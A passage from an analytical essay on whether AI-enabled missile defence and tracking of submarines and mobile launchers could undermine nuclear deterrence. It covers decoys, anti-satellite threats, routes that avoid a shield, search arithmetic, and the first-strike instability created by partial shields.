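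That claim depends heavily on the number of decoys. Twenty such missiles carry 320 warheads. If each warhead had ten perfect decoys, the defence would face 3,520 objects and need about 14,000 kill vehicles at four shots each, or roughly 700 interceptors carrying 20 apiece. At Pimpale's price of $3 million each, the interceptors would cost about $2 billion, plus silos. With 100 decoys per warhead, the defence would need about 6,500 interceptors, costing nearly $20 billion. A superpower could pay for either, so shooting at every object is not absurd if AI makes interceptors that cheap. The decoys would also use up some of the missile's payload. The calculation fails if all four shots at an object miss for the same reason, for example because the warhead is not where the kill vehicles expect it to be inside its balloon.

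The defence would do better to create a difference that the attacker cannot easily hide. Pimpale's laser pulses would do this by nudging light objects off course. In principle, they would also expose a warhead with a balloon fixed tightly around it, because the two would move together as one heavy object. A decoy would then have to be about as heavy as a warhead, and would take up a warhead's space on the missile.

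Nobody has fielded such a system. The Strategic Defense Initiative studied lasers and particle beams for the same purpose in the 1980s. More recently, the Pentagon worked on putting lasers on drones to track objects and tell them apart, but requested no money for it in its 2022 budget. Pimpale calls energy weapons high-risk. He thinks AI could speed up work on solid-state lasers in particular, because engineers can do most of the testing on the ground. His $20 billion estimate for the constellation doesn't include lasers.

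### The midcourse test record

The American midcourse system hit its target in 11 of 20 tests. With so few tests, its true success rate under test conditions could be anywhere from about 32 to 77 percent.

Those conditions favoured the defence. The American Physical Society reports that only two of the tests used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile. The Missile Defense Agency timed every successful test so that the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background. When the tests included decoys, the agency made them much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor beforehand to use that difference. In terms of the table above, the separation was large and the defender knew it in advance. By 2021 no test had included what the Pentagon calls complex countermeasures.

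The system has never faced several attacking missiles at once. In the system's only test with more than one interceptor, in March 2019, the Missile Defense Agency fired two at a single target launched from the Marshall Islands. The second left about 50 seconds after the first, according to Wasserbly's *US Ground-based Midcourse Defense missiles score first salvo intercept, MDA says*. In December 2023 the agency tested an interceptor that can leave one of its three stages unused. Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Agency Tests GMD Ability to Engage More Rapidly* explains that this could let crews engage a missile sooner. They would then have more time for a second attempt, but it wouldn't help them choose the right object.

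The US Navy's Aegis missile defence system has come closer to a realistic test than the midcourse system has. The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, reported for 2024 that Aegis had tracked a medium-range target that used countermeasures, distinguished it from them and intercepted it. However, the public summary doesn't describe the countermeasures, and a medium-range warhead is slower than an intercontinental one.

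The newest sensor is the Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska, which the United States built to separate warheads from other objects. It first tracked a live target representing an intercontinental missile on 23 June 2025, according to DVIDS's *Long Range Discrimination Radar (LRDR) successfully tracks ballistic missile during test (FTX-26a)*. The engagement that followed was simulated. DOT&E says the radar tracked a "threat complex", a missile's warhead together with the objects around it, but the public summary doesn't include how well the radar picked out the warhead.

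There is even less public evidence on whether AI can tell warheads from decoys. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the programme's first large tests checked command software and the links between sensors and weapons. These are the parts that AI is most likely to improve soon. The Pentagon keeps its detailed assessments secret, so better results may exist. But government auditors found in 2018 that the Missile Defense Agency had created its own models of enemy missiles without validation from the Defense Intelligence Agency. AI trained on those models would learn the agency's assumptions about enemy missiles, which could be wrong.

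### Attacking the satellites and radars

Interceptors in orbit are easy targets because they follow predictable paths only a few hundred kilometres up. A rocket that climbs straight to a satellite doesn't need to reach orbital speed, so it can be much smaller than the rocket that launched the satellite. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that small ground-launched weapons had a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over undefended Brilliant Pebbles.

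That ratio does not apply directly to a modern constellation. China and Russia have both tested weapons that destroy satellites by collision, but Lair and colleagues think these are much more expensive than the ones in the study. The ratio would also fall, to about 4 to 1, if AI made interceptors ten times cheaper and the attacker's weapons still cost the same. That would still favour the attacker.

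An attacker could clear the way for every missile in the Hami field by destroying one or two hundred interceptors shortly before launch. Of the 33,000 interceptors needed against Hami, only about 110 are within reach of the field at any moment. For each one lost, one more missile would get through, and the defender would have to add about 300 to the constellation to restore the margin.

The satellites could dodge, or the defence could fire at the weapons rising to attack them. Velikhov and his colleagues expected this and proposed very fast-burning rockets like the American Sprint, a short-range interceptor from the 1960s and 1970s that reached ten times the speed of sound in under five seconds. The defender could launch decoy satellites, but the thin air at 300 km would quickly drag the lightest ones down. Replacing lost satellites quickly would help in a long war, but not against an attack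 that comes minutes after a gap opens in the constellation.

The strongest reply is Pimpale's argument that few launchers would survive a first strike, that they would probably be out of touch with one another, and that many would have no anti-satellite weapons nearby. A submarine firing from the open ocean would have to get its missiles through the constellation without help.

Lasers on the ground can blind a satellite's sensors without destroying it. Russia has a mobile laser called Peresvet, which it uses to stop satellites photographing its mobile missile launchers. Russia's defence minister said in 2019 that at least five missile divisions had received it. China has fixed laser sites and has probably developed a mobile system. A laser needs a clear line of sight to the satellite. Pimpale points out that designers already plan for the loss of a few sensors. With enough overlapping satellites,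 an AI operator could detect that one was giving bad data and rely on the others.

An attacker could jam the links between satellites, and Wright warns that this could be highly disruptive even if it worked only near the launch site. Laser links are harder to jam than radio. Interceptors that could choose targets on their own, as the designers of Brilliant Pebbles intended, would also depend less on those links. This may be the most valuable way to use AI in operating the defence against such attacks, but it would mean authorising each interceptor to fire while cut off from its commanders.

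A nuclear explosion in orbit could damage satellites over a much wider area. American officials have said that Russia has a programme to put a nuclear weapon in low orbit, which would break the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. About a tenth of an evenly spread constellation would be in direct view of an explosion 400 km up. The explosion would also add radiation to the belts around the Earth, damaging other satellites as they passed through. The attacker would use one warhead and probably lose many of its own satellites. A country facing defeat might accept that, and North Korea has few satellites to lose. Its ruling party announced in February 2026 that it wanted "special assets" for attacking satellites, and Lair and colleagues would not be surprised if these included a nuclear-armed rocket.

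The defender can protect electronics against radiation, but this adds to the cost. It would have to protect the tracking and relay satellites as well as the interceptors, because the interceptors would have trouble finding targets without those satellites.

Nuclear explosions would also interfere with the radars that guide the midcourse defence. According to the American Physical Society, a one-megaton explosion 400 km up would leave a cloud of ionised gas more than 400 km wide, and early-warning radars could not track objects behind it. In Pentagon research from 1963, much weaker ionisation produced average tracking errors of 4 km and made objects appear up to 10,000 times larger or smaller on radar than they should. An attacker could set off a warhead deliberately, or design warheads to explode when an interceptor hits them. Higher-frequency radars would be less affected, but they would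 still have difficulty telling warheads from decoys. Machine learning could correct some of the distortion, but it could not recover signals the cloud had blocked.

### Going around the shield

A state that expects its ballistic missiles to fail can deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Some of these still begin with a large rocket, which interceptors in orbit could attack while its engines burn.

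A fractional orbital bombardment system puts a warhead into low orbit and brakes it before it completes a full circuit. The Soviet Union built one partly because it could approach the United States from the south, where there were no warning radars, and declared it operational in 1968. The United States responded by building a south-facing radar in Florida, and the Soviet Union began dismantling the system in 1982. China tested a similar system carrying a glide vehicle in 2021.

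Wright and Fetter show that a weapon sent into orbit could fly under today's American midcourse defence at a height of about 120 km. Current kill vehicles travel so fast that air at that height would heat them and blind their infrared sensors. Ground radars would first detect the weapon about 1,000 km away instead of 4,000 to 5,000 km. But reaching orbit takes extra speed, and the weapon needs a braking rocket, so a missile could deliver only a third to a half of its usual weight in warheads. A state with good decoys might not think that worthwhile. The weapon would gain little against a defence in orbit during the boost phase, because its booster would be as exposed as any other.

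Hypersonic gliders also launch on ballistic missiles. After release, they fly through the upper atmosphere and turn, so the defence cannot predict their path and the midcourse system cannot reach them. They are heavy, so a missile can carry fewer of them than ordinary warheads. Russia's Sarmat probably carries about ten ordinary warheads but can carry only three Avangard gliders, according to Pimpale. If every glider got through, switching to gliders would get more weapons past the defence once fewer than about three in ten ordinary warheads could get through.

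The United States is developing satellites to track gliders and an interceptor to hit them. DOT&E reported that an Aegis ship detected and tracked a manoeuvring hypersonic missile and carried out a simulated engagement. Pimpale thinks defences around major cities could handle the few gliders that survived a first strike, even without AI.

Bombers and cruise missiles avoid the orbital interceptors. They take hours to arrive, which gives fighters and ground-based missiles time to engage them. But a low-flying cruise missile stays below the horizon of most ground radars until it is close. Russia could use this route more easily than China, because it has far more warheads for bombers and is developing Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile with intercontinental range. Pimpale considers cruise missiles a lesser threat because existing weapons can shoot them down and a first strike would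 probably destroy the aircraft that carry them.

He is even less worried by Russia's nuclear-powered underwater drone, Poseidon. It can strike only near the coast, and outsiders have not confirmed that it works. He suggests placing sonar near major ports and using torpedoes to intercept it. But if Poseidon reaches the 100 knots Russia claims, a torpedo would probably have to meet it head-on, and the defender would have to guard a very long coast.

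A smuggled nuclear weapon needs no rocket. The main drawback for the attacker is having less control over it, because someone has to move it into the target country before a war and keep it hidden there. Its discovery could provoke the attack it was meant to deter.

| Route | Could interceptors in orbit stop it? | What AI-run sensors might add |
|---|---|---|
| Fractional orbit | Only while the booster burns | Early tracking from space, before ground radars can see it |
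| Hypersonic glider | Only while the booster burns | Continuous tracking of a dim object that keeps turning |
| Bomber or cruise missile | No | Picking out small aircraft from hours of satellite and radar data |
| Underwater drone | No | Separating a faint sound from the noise of the sea |
| Smuggled weapon | No | Flagging suspicious shipments, with many false alarms |

AI is more promising for operating the defence here than during the boost phase, because it would have hours to search the data and people would have time to check its findings. But each route needs its own sensors and weapons, and the weapons have to be near the places they protect. It also matters less that a drone or bomber is slow if a state is retaliating rather than striking first, because a weapon that takes more than a day to cross an ocean can still deter an attack if it is likely enough to arrive.

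### Who adapts faster

Pimpale's argument requires that a state with much better AI could stay ahead of its rival's countermeasures. Whether it could depends on what it would have to do to answer each one.

The defender could counter some of these attacks by updating its software. If a rival's lure rockets accelerated slightly too slowly to pass for real missiles, or a laser dazzled a few satellites, the defender could retrain the AI that operates its satellites and update the whole constellation within days. A rival with weaker AI would struggle to keep up, and might never learn that its lures no longer worked.

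Other answers, such as lasers to identify decoys, radiation-proof satellites and faster interceptors, require building and launching new hardware. The owner could introduce a new design with each year's replacement interceptors, but renewing the whole constellation would take about five years. Missiles often stay in service much longer, which gives the defence some advantage. The American Physical Society is more pessimistic and expects a defence in orbit to take a decade or more to build, and about as long again to improve significantly.

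The recent history of American missile defence gives little reason to expect quick hardware fixes without a large change in engineering. The Missile Defense Agency tried seven times in 15 years to repair or replace the kill vehicle on its midcourse interceptors. It cancelled the latest attempt in 2019 after the cost had tripled. Lockheed Martin says digital design has cut work on the Next Generation Interceptor from years to months. However, *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the interceptor still fell 18 months behind because of problems with its motor. AI might have caught the fault earlier, but design software alone doesn't remove this kind of delay.

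The attacker has trouble with hardware too. Russia's Sarmat failed several times before its second successful test in May 2026, and the launch that North Korea called a multiple-warhead test probably failed. Even so, a lagging state can choose countermeasures that are easy for it to build, such as balloons and unarmed rockets, which don't need advanced AI. Better motors are harder to build, but the basic designs are decades old.

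An attacker can have more test data on its missiles than the defender has on its interceptors. The US midcourse defence system has averaged less than one intercept test a year, while the US Navy fires its Trident missile about five times a year. An AI could propose many improvements to the defence, but it would need experiments to find out which ones work. More frequent and more realistic tests would probably help the defence as much as better software.

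The defender also needs data on its rival's countermeasures. The rival might have to flight-test decoys that imitate warheads, and the defender's satellites and radars could record those flights for an AI to study. But for balloons that hide warheads, the rival could run tests on the ground, where outsiders couldn't see them. The defender might then get its first good data on those balloons during a nuclear war, with only minutes to learn from it. Meanwhile, the rival could watch the defender's constellation for years, although it couldn't test its missiles against it.

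If both sides have advanced AI, the leader loses much of its advantage in speed. The attacker's AI could design decoy balloons that look like warheads to the defence's sensors, while the defence's AI searched for remaining differences between the two. The attacker would probably fool the sensors most of the time, because it can choose its disguise after they are in orbit. It could also use AI to make anti-satellite weapons cheaper and to find weak points in the constellation's coverage.

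Lasers that could sense an object's weight from its recoil would be the defence's best chance of escaping the contest over decoys, because better AI cannot make a light balloon recoil like a heavy warhead. The attacker might then do better to replace the decoys with more warheads, if it had enough of them. Progress on such lasers would therefore be a more important sign of a stronger defence than progress in image recognition. The attacker could still attack the lasers, however, and the lasers would not stop bombers or cruise missiles.

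A successful first strike might remove some of Russia's or China's countermeasures by destroying their laser sites, their anti-satellite rockets and most of the missiles they would need for a salvo. The missiles on a surviving submarine would still carry their decoys, and perhaps have faster-burning motors and a separate motor for each warhead. Pimpale's defence would therefore depend most on its layer of lasers, which nobody has built yet.

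## Finding submarines and mobile launchers before they fire

A shield that would fail against a full Russian attack might cope with the weapons left after a first strike. If the shield let through 5 percent of warheads, an attack with 1,500, roughly the number Russia or the United States has mounted on ballistic missiles, would land 75. If a first strike had cut the attack to 100 warheads, five would land. Many writers therefore think the outcome depends on whether a state with advanced AI could find its rival's hidden weapons before they were fired.

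Five may still be enough to deter. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a 2023 symposium chapter from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes the argument of optimists about deterrence that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because a small chance of retaliation is frightening. At this leakage, a leader who wanted a 90 percent chance that nothing landed could face at most two warheads, and one Russian submarine carries about 100.

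The attacker would therefore have to find almost every submarine and mobile launcher. AI would analyze the satellite images and sonar recordings, and would help build more and better sensors.

### The estimate that started the modern debate

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that technology was eroding states' ability to protect and hide their nuclear weapons. Counterforce means attacking an opponent's weapons rather than its cities. According to their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, the chance that a warhead from an American submarine would destroy a hardened silo rose from about 9 percent in 1985 to about 90 percent in 2017. If an attacker aimed two warheads at each of 200 silos, and each hit or missed independently, about 166 silos would have survived in 1985 and two in 2017.

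That calculation works only for stationary targets. For mobile launchers, the brief gives no number and instead compares today's sensors with those of the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. The coalition had far fewer radar satellites, drones and ground sensors than the United States has now. Lieber and Press concluded that hiding no longer guaranteed survival, though they still called finding mobile forces a major challenge.

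Snyder and Pelopidas objected in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that this argument had no valid technical basis in the case of American submarines. On launchers, FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) largely agreed with Lieber and Press. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, a study from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Li thought that China's DF-31 launchers might not survive an attack by an arsenal as large as America's, but doubted that a proposed American constellation of radar satellites could keep track of them if China took fairly simple precautions.

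### Keeping track of a truck

Mobile launchers are easier to find than submarines because they are large trucks on roads. Optical satellites need daylight and clear skies to photograph them, but radar satellites work at night and through cloud. Pimpale notes that better processing now lets even commercial radar satellites image moving trucks, which older ones could not.

Satellite coverage has improved quickly. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, compare two generations of commercial satellites. France's SPOT satellites of the 1980s cost $200 million each, and two of them could photograph a given place once a day in 10-metre detail. The American company Planet has 21 SkySats, which cost less than $5 million each. Together they can photograph a place six times a day in half-metre detail, and Planet plans to raise that to 30 times.

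Even 30 looks a day would leave long gaps. The table is based on a launcher driving at 40 km per hour with roads running in every direction, which overstates the area it could reach.

| Time between looks | Example | Distance the launcher could drive | Area it could be in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | SkySats today | 160 km | about 80,000 km² |
| 48 minutes | Planet's planned constellation | 32 km | about 3,200 km² |
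| 30 minutes | Radar satellites today, by Pimpale's estimate | 20 km | about 1,260 km² |
| 1 minute | A near-continuous radar constellation | 0.7 km | about 1.4 km² |

Halving the gap between satellite passes cuts the search area to a quarter. It also makes hiding harder. Launcher crews who know the satellites' orbits can park under cover during each pass and drive in between, but this stops working when the gap is close to zero. In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, MacDonald estimated that tracking would take 50 or more radar satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. Starting in 2028, the United States plans to launch satellites that track moving vehicles, and Pimpale thinks the United States and China could both have continuous radar coverage by 2030.

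China already has satellites that watch large areas constantly from 36,000 km up. Small Wars Journal (2025) puts the resolution of one of them, the radar satellite Ludi Tance-4, at about 20 metres. A missile truck is about that long, so it would show up as little more than a dot.

AI is most useful for sorting the images. States have plenty of pictures to train it on, since China parades its launchers through Beijing. But ordinary trucks vastly outnumber launchers, so even a low error rate would produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 launchers are on the roads among 100,000 ordinary trucks, and the software recognises 99 percent of the launchers but mistakes one truck in a thousand for a launcher. It would flag 99 launchers and 100 ordinary trucks, and miss one launcher.

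Tracing each vehicle back to its base would remove many of those false alarms, as long as the track never broke. But software that checked on a launcher once a minute and lost it once in every thousand checks would have only a 24 percent chance of following it for a full day without a break. The software could often find the launcher again, unless the launcher had driven into a tunnel with several decoys.

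### Netting, tunnels and decoys

The simplest way to protect mobile launchers is to disperse them. Russia and China keep most of theirs in known garrisons in peacetime and would send them out in a crisis. A government that saw a rival building a missile shield could keep its launchers moving permanently.

A defender can also jam radar satellites, but a jammer gives away its own position, so the defender would need decoy jammers as well. Deep valleys hide launchers from radar satellites, which look sideways, but not from an optical satellite directly overhead.

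Metal mesh over a road blocks radar much as the mesh in a microwave oven's door blocks microwaves. Optical satellites can see through it, so the road would also need a fabric cover. Mesh also interferes with phones and satellite navigation, which is why Pimpale expects governments to cover a few hundred miles of remote military road rather than public highways. The attacker might then use lasers on satellites to look for exhaust gas seeping out of the tunnels. Similar lasers already measure methane from industrial sites, but detecting one truck from orbit would need much more sensitive instruments. AI could speed up their development. The defender could seal the tunnels or use electric launchers.

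Pimpale argues that the defender in this contest would lose its cheap, mobile force and be left with expensive fixed shelters, like those the United States considered for its MX missile in the 1980s but abandoned. The defender would be worse off, but its launchers could still survive. MacDonald found in a thesis that cheap countermeasures could defeat tracking. Lalwani made a similar argument to 80,000 Hours, adding that in a crisis a state could attack the satellites to open gaps in coverage.

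A boost-phase defence could tolerate a few missed launchers better than one missed submarine. Each launcher carries one missile, so launchers scattered across a country would not fire a salvo from one place as a submarine does.

### What sensors can detect underwater

Seawater blocks radar, so satellites can image a submarine in port or on the surface but not when it is submerged on patrol. They might still detect it indirectly, because a moving submarine disturbs the water and radar can sometimes pick up the effect at the surface. However, Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, found no available evidence that this works reliably against submarines moving slowly at great depth, which is how they hide.

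Lasers can reach further into the water. Pimpale says they can detect a submarine down to about 200 metres, and China is trying to extend this to 500. Clouds and sea ice block them, though, and an attacker waiting for clear weather would need it over every submarine at once.

CSIS's *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare* argues that very sensitive new instruments, including magnetic ones, could nullify submarines' stealth. A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but the effect weakens with the cube of distance, so a detector has to be 1,000 times more sensitive to sense a submarine ten times further away. Pimpale cites a Chinese detector from 2017 with a range of about 6 km, which is long for a magnetic sensor but tiny compared with an ocean.

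Most proposals therefore rely on sound. During the Cold War, the United States laid underwater microphones across the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, which Soviet submarines had to cross to get near the American coast. The microphones picked up sound through a layer of the ocean that carries it for hundreds of miles. They gave only a rough position, so aircraft and submarines narrowed it down. Lieber and Press say that at times the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol.

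Submarines have since become much quieter. A British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009. In 2018 a retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress that the United States could not be highly certain of finding China's submarines in a crisis. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to follow them, about 50 in 2022, down from 96 in 1985. Warming seas may further shorten the range of sonar in the North Atlantic and western Pacific, according to Environmental Health News' *Warming oceans could help submarines hide better from sonar detection*.

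### Searching with drones

Underwater drones could make up for the shortage of attack submarines. Stefanick explains why searching for a moving target never guarantees success, since the submarine may slip into water the searchers have already covered. The standard formula for a random search is

chance of detection = 1 − *e*^(−*c*)

where *c* is the area swept divided by the area searched. Sweeping an area equal to the whole search zone gives a 63 percent chance of detection, and sweeping three times that area gives 95 percent.

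Suppose a drone moves at 10 km per hour and can detect a submarine up to 5 km away on either side. It would search 100 km² an hour. American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres. A thousand such drones would need 25 days to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a given submarine in 20 million km². Russia and China keep their submarines in smaller areas near their coasts, called bastions. In a bastion of 1 million km², the same drones would need about 30 hours, but Russia or China would be hunting the drones with ships, aircraft and sensors.

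These figures leave out false alarms. Stefanick notes that sonar software makes thousands or millions of decisions an hour about whether a noise is a submarine. Making it more sensitive catches fainter submarines but can swamp the operators with false alarms. After a detection, a drone still has to follow the submarine, often with a weak battery and no easy way to report the submarine's position without giving itself away. AI could help the drone navigate and make decisions on its own, and Pimpale suggests that small nuclear power sources could solve the battery problem. But the submarine could lead the drone past warships or sensors on its own side, a tactic the Soviets called "delousing".

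### Where the "transparent ocean" claim stands

The newest detailed study, *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026), concludes that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades. Of the technologies that Sanchez examined, which included quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics, only AI that processes passive sonar recordings improved detection, and the gain was incremental. An article in Asia Times, by contrast, suggests that the oceans may become transparent to sensors by the 2030s.

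Stefanick expects submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years, partly because the same sensors and drones are easier to use for protecting submarines near home than for hunting them in distant seas. Pimpale accepts that this may be right if both sides progress at a similar pace, but thinks a state with much better AI could build a surveillance network in two to four years, while its rival would need at least five to seven years to bring new submarines into service.

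If undersea sensing advanced ten times faster, as OpenAI's researchers imagine, Stefanick's 20 years of progress would take two, though factories would still have to build the sensors. An American lead isn't certain either. Horowitz (2026) told a congressional commission in *China's Undersea Strategy* that China was partway through arguably the most consequential expansion of undersea military power since the Cold War.

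| Target | What AI could get from data states already collect | What would need new sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher on an open road | Recognise it and learn its usual routes | Continuous tracking, with more radar satellites of a kind that already exists |
| Launcher in a covered tunnel | Guess its position from past routines | Detecting exhaust gas, or listening from the ground |
| Submarine near its own coast | Pick out fainter sounds in sonar recordings | Following it with drones in defended waters |
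| Submarine in the open ocean | Very little, because few sensors are close enough | Finding it at all, with thousands of drones or a new kind of satellite |

A sudden breakthrough in software could expose mobile launchers more easily than submarines. Submarines would become vulnerable only after a large construction programme, parts of which the rival would probably notice.

### Launch on warning

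Finding every submarine and mobile launcher would not be enough if the rival had already launched its silo missiles. Under a launch-on-warning policy, it would fire them when satellites and radars indicated an attack, before the incoming warheads landed. A shield built to stop the few missiles that survive a first strike would then have to stop missiles from entire silo fields.

It is unclear whether governments would launch their missiles before an incoming attack landed. American policy permits it, but in 1997 a White House official said the United States would wait for detonations before retaliating. False alarms are one reason for caution. In 1980 Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a call at night saying that hundreds of missiles were on their way. He was about to phone Carter when he learned in a second call that it was a mistake.

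Soviet planners mostly expected to absorb an attack before retaliating, because they trusted their silos and mobile launchers to survive. Russia and China now seem to be moving towards launch on warning. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy allows a nuclear response to reliable information about a massive attack crossing its border, and a Chinese military text describes firing before enemy warheads explode.

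Pimpale suspects that all three powers would in practice wait for at least one explosion. An attacker could not count on this, because even AI that could locate every launcher could not reliably predict what a frightened leader would do.

### Would tracking ever be certain enough?

A shield could make up for imperfect tracking only if it were very strong. The table shows the chance that no submarine warhead lands if a rival has five submarines at sea, each carrying 100 warheads. It assumes that the attacker has the same independent chance of finding and destroying each submarine, and that the shield stops each warhead independently.

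| Chance of destroying each submarine | No shield | Shield with 5% leakage | 1% leakage | 0.1% leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 33% | 51% | 91% |
| 95% | 77% | 77% | 85% | 98% |
| 99% | 95% | 95% | 97% | 99.5% |

A shield that lets through 5 percent of warheads barely changes the odds of avoiding any hits, because at least one warhead from a missed submarine would almost certainly get through. The shield would reduce the damage, which matters to a leader prepared to lose a few cities. But a leader who wanted no hits at all would need near-perfect tracking or a near-perfect shield, as well as success against the silos, bombers and mobile launchers.

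Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that any leader would trust tracking enough to attack. Those who disagree can point out that a navy can test its tracking in peacetime, although it cannot rehearse the attack. Satellite images can show how many submarines have left port, and a navy that claims to be following all of them can check its tracks when they return. An American admiral who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the 1980s said of Soviet missile submarines that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

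Years of accurately tracking a rival's submarines and mobile launchers could make a leader much more confident of finding them than a computer simulation would. But the rival may be saving its best decoys, jammers and quietest routes for a crisis, so the tracking could get worse just when the leader trusted it most.

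## The risk of war while such a defence is being built

Any shield good enough to make nuclear weapons obsolete would take years to build. Golden Dome's two stages are due in 2028 and 2035, and Pimpale allows three to five years for construction even with advanced AI. During those years, the partly built shield would do little against a full Russian or Chinese attack, but it might stop much of what either country could fire back after a first strike had destroyed most of its weapons. Its owner would then have more to gain from striking first than it had without a shield, and its rivals could realize this.

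A nuclear balance has first-strike stability when neither side feels it must start a war merely for fear of annihilation if it waits (Sankaran, 2025, *The motivations and unintended consequences of the US pursuit of missile defense*). A partial shield can weaken that stability even if nobody wants a war.

### A worked case

In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) compared what a country loses if it strikes first with what it loses if it waits and its rival strikes. The same comparison works for two imaginary countries, A and B, with round numbers:

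- Each has 1,000 warheads.
- The side that strikes first fires 500 at the other's nuclear forces, destroying 90 percent of them, and 500 at its cities.
- The victim fires its remaining 100 warheads at the attacker's cities.
- If *n* warheads land on a country's cities, it loses a share 1 − *e*^(−*n*/30) of its people and industry. That is 63 percent for 30 warheads and 96 percent for 100.
- A partial shield can engage 100 of the warheads heading for cities, and stops 90 of them.
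- A nearly perfect shield can engage all 1,000 warheads, whatever their targets, and stops 99.9 percent.

| Who has a shield | A's loss if A strikes first | A's loss if B strikes first | B's loss if B strikes first | B's loss if A strikes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 96% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| A only, partial | 28% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Both, partial | 28% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| Both, nearly perfect | 3% | 2% | 3% | 2% |

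Without shields, A saves almost nothing by striking first. A partial shield does little for A if B strikes first, because 410 of B's 500 warheads still land on A's cities. But if A strikes first, only ten of B's surviving warheads get through.

Suppose A's leaders think there is some chance that B is about to attack, and that otherwise there will be no war. Their expected loss from waiting is that chance multiplied by 100 percent. Without a shield, striking first looks better than waiting only if they put the chance at 96 percent or more, but the shield lowers this threshold to 28 percent.

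B would lose as much as before if it launched a nuclear first strike, so it has no new reason to launch one. But A now needs much less provocation to attack, and B can reverse this by disabling A's shield, which would put A's losses back at 96 percent. Both countries therefore have a reason to move first, A against B's missiles and B against A's satellites. If both have partial shields, each has a strong incentive to launch a nuclear first strike. Nearly perfect shields remove that incentive, so the danger is greatest when shields are partial.

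Most of A's advantage also comes late in construction. If A struck first with half of its partial shield in place, it would still lose 84 percent. With three-quarters in place it would lose 66 percent, and with the whole partial shield, 28 percent.

The result depends heavily on how many of B's weapons survive. If 200 warheads survived instead of 100, A would lose 97 percent even with its shield. Advanced AI could push the two countries towards the dangerous case as an engineer, by enlarging A's shield, and as an operator, by helping A find the submarines and mobile launchers that B expects to survive.

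The case also assumes that leaders decide by calculation. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, thought that leaders in a crisis were more likely to feel compelled to act than to be tempted by a calculated advantage. The 28 percent therefore measures pressure but poorly predicts when anyone would fire.

Cold War analysts reached similar conclusions with more detailed models. In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, Kent and Thaler (1990) found that nationwide defences against the other superpower's missiles generally reduced stability. They thought a small defence against accidental launches and third countries might be safe, but the first phase of Reagan's programme seemed too big to count as one.

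### An arms race

B's simplest remedy is to ensure that more of its warheads survive. This can restore deterrence for a while, but it is expensive and leaves both countries with more warheads to fire if war comes anyway.

The United States was in B's position in the 1960s, when the Soviet Union was building missile defences. Sankaran describes how Pentagon planners prepared for a "greater than expected" threat, meaning a Soviet shield better than the highest intelligence estimates. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said in 1967 that it did not make "much difference what the evidence indicates", because planners had to assume that a limited defence could become a very capable one. The United States put several warheads on each missile. By the late 1960s it could destroy half the Soviet population and 80 percent of Soviet industry, although the Pentagon had judged that destroying 20 percent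 of the population and half the industry would be enough to deter the Soviet Union.

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was meant to stop this cycle. It banned defences based in space and limited each side to two defended sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 amendment cut the limit to one site. President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave, and the treaty ended in June 2002.

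For more than 20 years afterwards, American governments insisted that their defences were aimed only at states such as North Korea. Russia and China doubted it. In 2011 Dmitry Medvedev, then Russia's president, warned of a new arms race over American plans to put interceptors in Romania and Poland. In 2016 China objected to an American system in South Korea. Greg Thielmann, a former State Department official quoted by Sankaran, recalled that American officials had "ridiculed" Russian worries that the ship-launched SM-3 could hit intercontinental missiles. By 2020 the Pentagon had scheduled a test of the SM-3 against such a target.

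Trump's order of January 2025 called for a defence against peer adversaries, dropping the old assurance that American missile defences were not aimed at Russia or China. Russian and Chinese planners who had assumed the worst were right about the direction of American policy, but they still have little information about the system itself. The Pentagon refused to brief the Congressional Budget Office on Golden Dome's design, according to the Arms Control Association. Foreign planners, who know less than Congress, have good reason to plan for a "greater than expected" system.

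Russia's public reaction has hardened since then. In May 2025 China said the shield had "clear offensive implications", while the Kremlin called it a "sovereign matter" for the United States (TRT World, *China reckons US 'Golden Dome' plan risks space militarisation*). A year later Putin and Xi jointly called it "an obvious threat to strategic stability" (The Straits Times, *Russia and China scold the United States over 'Golden Dome' plans*). They objected in particular to plans for destroying missiles "before they are launched". Trump's order does ask for both that ability and a shield, the combination that makes A dangerous in the worked case. In October 2026 a Russian foreign ministry official said Golden Dome would soon put weapons in orbit, the state news agency RIA Novosti reported.

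Russia could add warheads quickly. SIPRI estimates that it has about 2,000 for its land-based and submarine missiles but only about 1,600 mounted on them, so it could load roughly 400 more without making new ones. Until February 2026, New START limited Russia and the United States each to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. Verification had already broken down by then, because inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, although both governments said they still respected the limits.

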